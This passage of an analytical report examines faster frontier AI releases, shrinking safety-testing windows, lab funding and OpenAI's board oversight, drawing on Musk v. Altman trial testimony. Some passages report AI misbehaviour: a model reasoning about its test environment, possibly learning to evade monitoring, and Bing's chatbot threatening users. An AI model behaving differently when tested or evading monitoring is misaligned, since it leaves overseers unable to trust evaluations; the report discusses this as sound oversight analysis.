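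So users have had to absorb both more releases and more total change each year, which weakens the argument that frequent releases are gentler. The finding mainly covers programming and mathematics, where labs can train models more easily because computers can check answers automatically. It also points to a technical cause, since the break came with reasoning models in 2024.

### How long do evaluators get?

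In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers got up to six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but some got less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who had worked on testing o3 called the haste "reckless".

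Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* also cites a person who said that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. According to a 2024 report it relays, OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests. A source said, "We basically failed at the process."

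OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated safety framework.

Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint about time, because a test that took two months in 2022 may take much less now, but it does not explain why OpenAI would skip a test. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see whether they could help with misuse such as building biological weapons, but reportedly did so only with older, less capable models. Former staff also objected that evaluators were testing unfinished versions, known as checkpoints. OpenAI said these were nearly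 identical to the models it released.

Later evidence is more mixed on whether safety testing fell from months to days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects dates from the labs' safety documents and from outside evaluators. The table combines these with the Financial Times figures.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Staff and outside testers | Up to six months |
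| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 | April 2025 | Staff and outside testers | Days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

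METR had GPT-5 for longer than some testers had o3, so the testing window has not shrunk with every release. The rows also measure different things. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, worked on GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April, leaving two weeks to act on the results. All the later windows are much shorter than the six months reported for GPT-4, and Anthropic's are no longer than OpenAI's.

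Frequent releases make long testing periods awkward. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. If each had needed six months of testing, Anthropic would have been testing about three Opus models at once, and users would have received each model after testing had begun on the next two.

More time would not solve every problem, however. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR concluded that, without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, a traditional test before release could not determine whether training was teaching models to evade the company's monitoring.

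### OpenAI's code red

The best-documented case of a lab changing its plans because of a rival came in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November, and Altman responded by declaring a "code red". OpenAI paused non-core projects and redirected teams to speed up development, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

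Whether the code red set that date is disputed. Shortly before the launch, the journalist Tom Warren reported, in an article reposted by TechYes, that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward under pressure from competitors. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reported that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release to improve the model further. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI executives added that selected customers had already been testing the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI must therefore have finished the model before the code red.

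These accounts are mostly compatible. If GPT-5.2 already existed, Google's release cannot have made OpenAI build it faster, but it could still have brought the launch forward. If Warren is right, the launch moved by less than three weeks, since the original date was also in December. The code red also delayed several other OpenAI projects, so competition sped up one deployment and slowed others.

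This kind of reaction probably explains little of the increase in release frequency. If a lab brings every release forward by two weeks, the gaps between releases stay the same. To go from a model every 73 days to one every 18, labs have to finish models more often. A code red could help with that only by moving people and computing power onto the next model.

### Pressure from investors and customers

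Investors have openly asked for faster releases. On Google's July 2026 earnings call, analysts from JPMorgan and Barclays pressed Pichai about the company's late flagship model and a release schedule that trailed rivals, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. Pichai answered that Google's plans for Gemini 4 included releasing models "almost at a monthly cadence".

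Pichai could promise frequent releases more easily than more capable models. On the same call, he said the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models", according to The Decoder, and Google was still training one. In November, Artificial Analysis said Google was continuing to speed up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, which was only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon but cost about 17% less per task.

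Customers reward new models too. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a web-hosting company, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. A lab that releases nothing for a few months could lose much of that business. Cause and effect are hard to separate, though, because customers can only switch this quickly if labs keep releasing new models.

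Customers also don't necessarily want the most capable model. Tunguz found that 84% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many labs' models, went to models that were not state of the art. The six most popular delivered about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. OpenRouter's data excludes customers who buy directly from the labs, so the true share of frontier use is probably higher. Still, labs in such a market benefit more clearly from frequent, cheap releases such as Gemini Flash than from faster progress at the frontier.

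In September 2026, Altman told CNBC that all the labs were speeding up, partly because people were back from their summer holidays. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which reports on the interview, also mentions competition for customers' budgets and OpenAI's and Anthropic's moves toward stock market listings.

### How much of the speed-up is due to profit?

AI does a growing share of AI development, which could speed up releases whatever a lab's motives. Anthropic reported that Claude could independently lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026, but 26% by August. The average gap between Anthropic's model releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second, by 新智元's count. At OpenAI, AI agents were putting in 3.1 times as many working days as human researchers by mid-August.

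The timing fits Anthropic's recent acceleration, but not the longer trend. In Keenable's tally, annual releases had quadrupled by 2025, before Claude could lead 1% of the work. Tunguz's industry-wide release rate also stayed flat in the months when Claude's share rose fastest. AI that only helped human engineers write code may have contributed earlier, and some labs may have gained much more from it than others.

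Cheaper training could also speed up releases, because a lab can afford more training runs each quarter. SwiftAlerts cites FlashAttention-4, software that by March 2026 reached 71% utilization on Nvidia's B200 chips. Small models such as Google's Flash take less computing power to modify, so several teams can test changes at once. But a lab can also use these savings to train one larger model, as Google did with Gemini 4.

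Automated testing explains short testing windows better than it explains frequent releases. If a lab cuts testing from six months to one week, it releases its next model almost six months sooner. After that, it still releases models only as often as it finishes building them, unless a shortage of testers had been delaying releases.

National rivalry gives labs a motive that does not depend on profit. Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, Altman wrote that "the world needs to understand where AI is going" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Astra*). Reece adds that open-weight models from China will keep advancing whatever the frontier labs do. But Chinese labs are also commercial rivals, so the same release might serve either national rivalry or profit.

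The profit motive alone cannot explain which labs sped up. All five labs in SwiftAlerts' plot faced competition, yet only two showed sustained acceleration, and Google could not produce its flagship on time even with investors asking for it. Technical ability evidently limits how often a lab can release a good model. Motives matter more once the model is ready, when the lab must choose between releasing it and testing it longer. The direct evidence of commercial pressure, from the Financial Times' sources and Warren's account of GPT-5.2, also concerns this choice. It suggests competition has shortened testing and may have moved one release by days or weeks.

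These data cannot show what share of the overall speed-up is due to profit, because they include no comparable frontier lab with similar staff, chips and AI tools but no customers or investors to satisfy. The technical explanations also depend on commerce, because investors and customers pay for most of the chips and engineers that make frequent releases possible.

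## Can a lab stay at the frontier without commercial money?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a court in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year. In 2017, when OpenAI relied on donations, it spent about $30 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). At those figures, spending grew about 2.3 times a year. The $137 million in cash donations that OpenAI raised as a non-profit would pay for one day of computing at the 2026 rate.

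The comparison is a little unfair, because part of the $50 billion pays for running models for customers, an expense that a lab without customers would not have. But research alone now costs far more than donors have ever given an AI lab.

### What the frontier costs

The final training run of GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model of 2019, cost roughly $50,000 in computing, by common outside estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by Epoch AI, shows that by July 2026 the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

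The final training run is only a small part of the expense of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs for released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. A donor who paid for those final runs would have covered only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing costs that year.

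Anthropic's costs have risen even faster than OpenAI's. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's plans to set up its own data centres. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build.

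Sales cover much of the cost of computing. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure took about 55% of Anthropic's revenue, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). But Anthropic also borrows against future sales. When it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme, much of it arranged before revenue jumped in 2026.

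A charity can sell services and borrow money, as many hospitals do, but it cannot sell shares, and a lender would want some prospect of income. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. All five sell products or belong to companies that do.

### OpenAI's founders look for money

In 2015, OpenAI's founders did not expect to need so much hardware. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote to Elon Musk in early 2016 that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017, he thought the smallest cluster able to compete had grown 10 to 100 times, because researchers could now use hundreds of chips for one experiment. In July he wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000. That would have cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, which a charity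 could afford. But he also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and estimated that the hardware needed to build AGI would cost at most $10 billion.

OpenAI (2024) published these emails while Musk was suing it for abandoning its charitable purpose, so it had good reason to pick ones in which Musk wanted a company, and there are many of them. In November 2015 Altman proposed a charity whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better. In July 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI stay a research charity until the end of the year, become a for-profit company in 2018 and later become a government project.

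The plan failed over who would run the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority stake and initial control, and his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the plan in September 2017. One version gave Musk four seats on a 12-member board and the other three founders one each. Musk told jurors in 2026 that his majority stake was supposed to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

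Brockman and Sutskever refused five days later because they feared that Musk would end up with sole control of AGI. They also admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had swayed their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected sooner. They were drawn to profit before OpenAI had investors or a legal form that permitted it.

Musk told them to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Jurors saw this exchange too, according to IBTimes UK's *Smoking Gun Memo Rocks OpenAI Trial as Elon Musk Faces 'Painful' Grilling*. OpenAI's lawyer said in an opening statement that Musk stopped donations of $5 million a quarter during the dispute (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk had given about $38 million in all.

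In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He proposed merging it into Tesla, the carmaker he runs, where by OpenAI's account it would have had an immediate budget of $1 billion. The staff did not want to work at Tesla. The founders had also considered selling a cryptocurrency to the public, but Musk thought it would destroy their credibility, and Brockman said the others had been starting to agree.

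Brockman's reply to Musk is probably the best evidence that OpenAI needed investors. Brockman had been talking to rich people who believed AGI was possible within ten years, and reported that they had an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite" for investments. He also wrote that staff who left OpenAI did so almost entirely because of pay, which a charity can't supplement with shares. Yet in the same email he urged the founders to try their best to remain a non-profit.

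The case that a lab needs commercial money is weaker than it sounds, however. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk answered that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". So when OpenAI changed its form three months later, it had enough money to stay open but not enough to keep up with Google. Sutskever had written in 2017 that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year, and that requirement accounts for nearly all of the expense. A charity willing to stay two years behind, or to study other people's models, could have carried on with donations.

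Musk's lawyers offered a less flattering explanation, that the founders wanted to get rich. The Next Web's *Brockman's diary called it a lie. Now a jury will hear it* reports that Brockman used the words "a lie" about the non-profit commitment in a 2017 diary entry. The jury sided with OpenAI, but the founders could easily have had both motives.

### Why investors wanted the cap removed

OpenAI's capped-profit company, created in March 2019, raised a little over $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft, about eight times the cash donors had given. Microsoft's investment reached $13 billion by 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

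This money affected deployment almost at once. By its own account, OpenAI had to show by 2020 that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more money, so it built its first product. This is unusually direct evidence that a need for capital led to a release. A donor-funded OpenAI might still have let people use GPT-3, since it had published earlier models, but it would have had less reason to charge for access and find as many customers as possible.

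Even a cap on returns as high as 100 times the investment, which OpenAI set for its first round, could put investors off. Suppose an investor thinks OpenAI has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times the stake and will otherwise return nothing. Without a cap, the average return is ten times the stake. With the cap, it falls to exactly the stake, so there is no point in taking the risk. The cap therefore mattered most to the investors who believed most strongly in AGI. OpenAI had also said in 2019 that it expected lower caps in later rounds, which a smaller success could have reached.

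By the end of 2024, OpenAI was saying that investors wanted ordinary shares, which are easier to value and sell. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could cut its $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025, according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. The $20 billion at risk was about 150 times the total cash donations OpenAI had ever received.

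OpenAI had also planned to end the charity's control of the company, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Altman told reporters that SoftBank was still committed to investing the full amount. Large investors seem willing to accept a charity's control as long as nothing limits what their shares can earn.

### Developers without a frontier product

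Several developers have tried to do without a commercial frontier model, some on public or charitable money and one on investors' money alone.

| Developer | Money | Best model released | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Donated computing, later grants | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | Weaker than GPT-3, from mid-2020 |
| BigScience | French public computing worth about €3 million | BLOOM, July 2022 | As large as GPT-3 but generally weaker, two years later |
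| Ai2 | Paul Allen's fortune; $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia in 2025 | Olmo 3, November 2025 | Close to open-weight models of its own size, far behind the largest closed ones |
| Apertus | About CHF 20 million and 10 million hours of chip time for the Swiss programme behind it | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Roughly level on some tests with Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024 |
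| LawZero | $40 million from philanthropists; up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | No frontier model | Nothing to compare |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $7 billion from investors | None by late August 2026 | Unknown |

Volunteers on a chat server started EleutherAI in 2020 because they wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3. The group became a formal non-profit in 2023 and has since mostly studied how models learn. BigScience brought together more than a thousand researchers for about a year and finished in 2022. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus.

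Neither these three developers nor Ai2 got near the frontier, but not all of them were trying to. BLOOM's developers cared about covering 46 languages, and Apertus covers more than a thousand. Ai2 mainly serves researchers. Their budgets were also tiny compared with those of commercial labs, so their results reflect what governments and donors chose to spend more than what a well-funded public lab could do.

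LawZero has more money and a different aim. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched it in June 2025, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that its funding was philanthropic. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to make honest predictions and monitor other developers' AI agents. In July 2026 it produced a mathematical framework, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as a formal safety case. In September LawZero (2026) announced the Canadian and German money, which would pay for about a day and a half of OpenAI's computing.

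LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that neither markets nor governments could press it to compromise on safety, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Its protection from governments must now be weaker, since two governments provide most of its known funding and Canada expects "sovereign" computing infrastructure from it. But LawZero could affect the frontier without reaching it if other labs used its monitor. A monitor probably needs to understand the agents it monitors, so LawZero cannot fall too far behind the frontier.

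Investors have put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence (SSI) without a product. Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, planning to work directly towards safe superintelligence and release nothing on the way (余, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, 2026). It raised $1 billion that September, when it had ten employees, and $2 billion more in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion (IT之家, *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI*, 2026). Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in July 2026. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

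SSI has escaped the pressure to release early versions, but its investors presumably expect an enormous return eventually, so it still has an incentive to reach superintelligence first. Its plan could also make deployment very disruptive if it succeeded, because the public would face the whole change at once, with no weaker models to learn from. SSI may not keep to this plan. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a first product might be close.

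### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind stayed at the frontier for years with little to sell because Google paid for it. Google bought the London lab in 2014. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. In 2019 the lab lost £477 million, more than four times all the cash donors had given OpenAI.

DeepMind's leaders wanted Google to fund the lab without controlling it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated for years over a separate legal structure and had proposed one that non-profits use. They argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind had little bargaining power because it relied on Google for its budget and computers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and the combined lab now builds Gemini.

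OpenAI might have been in much the same position inside Tesla. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to buying a chip company through Tesla, arguing that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission.

### Must a lab become commercial first?

OpenAI itself is the strongest counterexample. It was still a charity funded by donations when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it created the capped-profit company. GPT-2 was among the best language models in the world, and it helped persuade other labs that making such models larger was worthwhile. So a lab could affect the frontier without first becoming commercial, at least when a leading language model cost about $50,000 to train.

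In 2026 a charity could perhaps afford to follow the frontier at a distance. Denain and Wu report that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over a year, roughly the size of LawZero's government grant. Followers can save money by learning from the leaders' papers and model outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If copying saves on experiments, a follower should be able to spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax spent about 23% on them, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai spent only 12%, so the evidence is thin.

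A charity that followed commercial labs in this way would still depend on them to do the expensive exploratory research. It could not delay when a new capability first reached the public, because the leading labs would set that date. It might still influence those labs by giving away a model nearly as good as theirs, but that depends on how closed labs respond to open weights.

Only governments could plausibly replace commercial money at the frontier. Several could have afforded the roughly $10 billion that OpenAI estimated in 2019 it would need to build AGI, and Brockman's 2017 plan ended with a government project. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $10 billion on computing every three months.

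## Did OpenAI's non-profit board slow its releases?

OpenAI held several models back for months while a non-profit board controlled it, but there is no public evidence that the board ordered any of those delays. Executives and staff decided when to release models, and the outside directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch only after it happened.

Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose. Former directors and executives gave sworn evidence at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Few of them were neutral. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, has worked for several of Musk's companies and has four children with him, according to Local News Matters (2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has co-founded another AI company. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October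 2025, records that Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

### The Charter

In April 2018, OpenAI published a statement of principles called the Charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

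A lab that kept this promise would have no enmity, in the sense used in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, towards a careful rival. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was careful and how close it was to AGI, so it would never have to stop if it thought every serious competitor was reckless. It planned to settle the details case by case.

The promise also applied only to the final stage of the competition to build AGI. Before then, the Charter was, if anything, a reason to hurry, because OpenAI argued in it that a lab had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society. The Charter did not require board approval for releases or set a minimum testing period.

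### How long OpenAI held each model

| Model | Ready or announced | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Announced February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| GPT-3 | Announced May 2020 | November 2021 | 18 months |
| ChatGPT | Underlying model trained by early 2022 | November 2022 | 8–10 months |
| GPT-4 | Trained by August 2022 | March 2023, to paying subscribers | 7 months |

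The gaps are only a rough guide to caution. ChatGPT's is longer than GPT-4's, yet OpenAI prepared the launch in about two weeks.

GPT-2 is the clearest case of OpenAI holding a model back on safety grounds. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters compared with 1.5 billion in the largest. It said it was worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released bigger versions in May and August while looking for signs of misuse, then released the largest in November.

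OpenAI persuaded some researchers to limit the release of their own models, but one team that disagreed was enough to end the delay. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy and decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI's staff, and two other groups adopted staged releases for their own language models. But in August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters, which had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. The public therefore waited about six months for a model of this kind instead of nine.

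When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

GPT-2's staged release also doesn't show whether the board would have put safety before revenue, because OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019 and lost little by delaying. It does suggest that creating a capped-profit company in March 2019 had no immediate effect on OpenAI's caution, since the staged release continued for another eight months.

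Offering GPT-3 through a programming interface served both safety and revenue. OpenAI opened the interface to selected developers in June 2020, kept a waiting list until November 2021, and reviewed developers' apps before they could offer them to the public. It said that sales would help pay for research, that few companies could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the interface.

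A profitable software company could have had those same reasons, so it is hard to attribute this delay to the board. A company with too few chips to serve everyone would also keep a waiting list. Still, 18 months is a long time to turn customers away, and a lab that cared only about revenue would probably have dropped some of the reviews sooner.

### ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's staff were preparing to release GPT-4 early the next year when executives told them to put out a chatbot within two weeks, using an updated version of an older model. Kevin Roose, who reported this in The New York Times in February 2023, wrote that some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4 came out. Fear of competition evidently hastened the launch, even though a charity's board had full legal control of the company.

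Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who joined the board in 2021, testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She was used to the board not knowing things, and had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and fellow board member, also testified that nobody had told the board about the launch. Zilis said the board voiced "extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

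"The board" must mean the outside directors here, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors but worked at OpenAI. The executives may also not have considered ChatGPT a matter for the board. They called it a research preview, and developers could already use closely related models through OpenAI's API. Few people at the company expected it to gain a million users in five days.

Even with more notice, the outside directors might well have approved ChatGPT's launch. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes a Business Insider report that Toner testified ChatGPT's safety was not their main worry when they later dismissed Altman. But Altman's 2015 proposal would have required the board's approval before dangerous releases. Seven years later, the directors had no reliable way of hearing about a major launch beforehand, so they could not have delayed it.

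### GPT-4 and Microsoft's early access

OpenAI spent much longer preparing GPT-4 for release than it had spent on ChatGPT. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, and some testers had access to it for up to six months. This is the best evidence that OpenAI was willing to hold back a valuable model for safety work, though it was also turning GPT-4 into a product during those months.

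The board's part in the delay seems to have been small. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, was alarmed by how readily an early version of GPT-4 helped with harmful requests, and he took his concerns to a board member. By Labenz's account, the board member had not tried the model.

Some of the public also used GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Five weeks later it disclosed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since the launch. Microsoft had limited the length of conversations ten days after the launch because the chatbot had insulted and threatened some users.

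Microsoft had run an even earlier test in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review potentially risky models before release. It was separate from the non-profit's board of directors. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before this panel had reviewed it. Toner also testified that Microsoft had released a version without the panel's approval, according to Local News Matters. Windows Central relays a report that Altman did not mention the test when he met with the directors. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the report's allegations.

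The Wall Street Journal reported a similar problem in March 2025. Altman had told the directors in late 2022 that the safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

The India test was probably small, and nobody at the trial seems to have claimed that it hurt anyone. The test matters because the non-profit controlled OpenAI but not Microsoft. Once a partner has a copy of a model and the right to use it, a delay at the lab may not delay the public's access. The safety panel was supposed to prevent this, but it could do so only if Microsoft waited for its decisions.

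### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. Witnesses disagreed about whether the safety panel reviewed it.

Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without a review and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. McCauley accused Altman of misleading people about the same thing. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model could skip the panel (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Sutskever's deposition links this exchange to GPT-4 Turbo. But according to AI Directory, a website that summarized Murati's testimony, she checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, got a different account and made sure that the model went through the panel.

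In a memo to the outside directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of lying about the review. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the panel had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He had believed what Murati told him and had not asked Kwon.

The non-profit board did not delay GPT-4 Turbo in either Murati's or Toner's version of events. If Murati is right, the model was reviewed because one executive insisted on it, and if Toner is right, it was released without a review.

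### OpenAI's side

OpenAI's main defence at the trial concerned its need for money and what its leaders had promised, not particular releases. Altman argued that a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury there was no evidence that its leaders had committed to running it as a non-profit, Bloomberg Government reported.

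Sutskever supported the argument about money. When the judge asked whether the technology could have become powerful without large investments, he said it was "the difference between an ant and a cat", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

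Several of OpenAI's critics also gave only limited support to Musk's case on safety. Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", which is a complaint about management, and she wanted him to stay as chief executive. Campbell had watched OpenAI shift from research towards products and left after it dissolved her team, but she thought xAI, Musk's own company, probably had a worse approach to safety.

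Musk's testimony did not support the idea that OpenAI would have moved more slowly under him. He agreed that operating as a for-profit creates "some safety risk" and that this applied to xAI too, Bloomberg Government reported. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, told jurors that he had once called Musk's rushed timeline unsafe and "reckless", and that Musk responded by calling him a jackass. Colleagues, including the future Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, gave Achiam a trophy to mark the occasion, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk was OpenAI's biggest donor and did not need it to make him money, so this is a small piece of evidence that founders can rush without a profit motive.

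None of this rebuts the testimony that the board didn't know about ChatGPT. Even if OpenAI was right to raise the money and was safer than xAI, its board could still have played no real part in its releases.

### The dismissal of Altman

The board's strongest formal power was to dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Investors had no vote. For most of 2023 the directors could not easily have used this power, because too many of them were Altman's allies. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left that year. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outside directors: McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. With Sutskever's vote, the outside directors had a majority.

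At the request of the three outside directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it to them in a form that would disappear, because he feared it would leak. On Friday 17 November 2023, the four directors removed Altman and said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

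The board does not seem to have dismissed Sam Altman to slow OpenAI down. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, gave his lack of honesty and resistance to oversight as reasons. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board, which reported in March 2024 that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in that finding, but the finding fits the testimony of the directors who voted for the dismissal.

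The chief executive's honesty still had some bearing on the pace of releases, because the directors could not judge whether a model needed more testing if they could not believe what he told them about its safety review. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about the board's oversight of the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

The board's choice of a replacement is some evidence that dismissing Altman could have affected the pace of releases. Murati took over at first, but on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Two months earlier, Shear had written that if AI development was moving at a speed of ten, it should aim for one or two. But he also said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

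### Why the board gave in

The staff turned against the board almost at once. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back.

Money was one reason. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The directors, who held no shares themselves, put that sale in doubt when they dismissed Altman. An employee who had expected to sell $1 million of shares before the end of the year might have ended up with nothing to sell.

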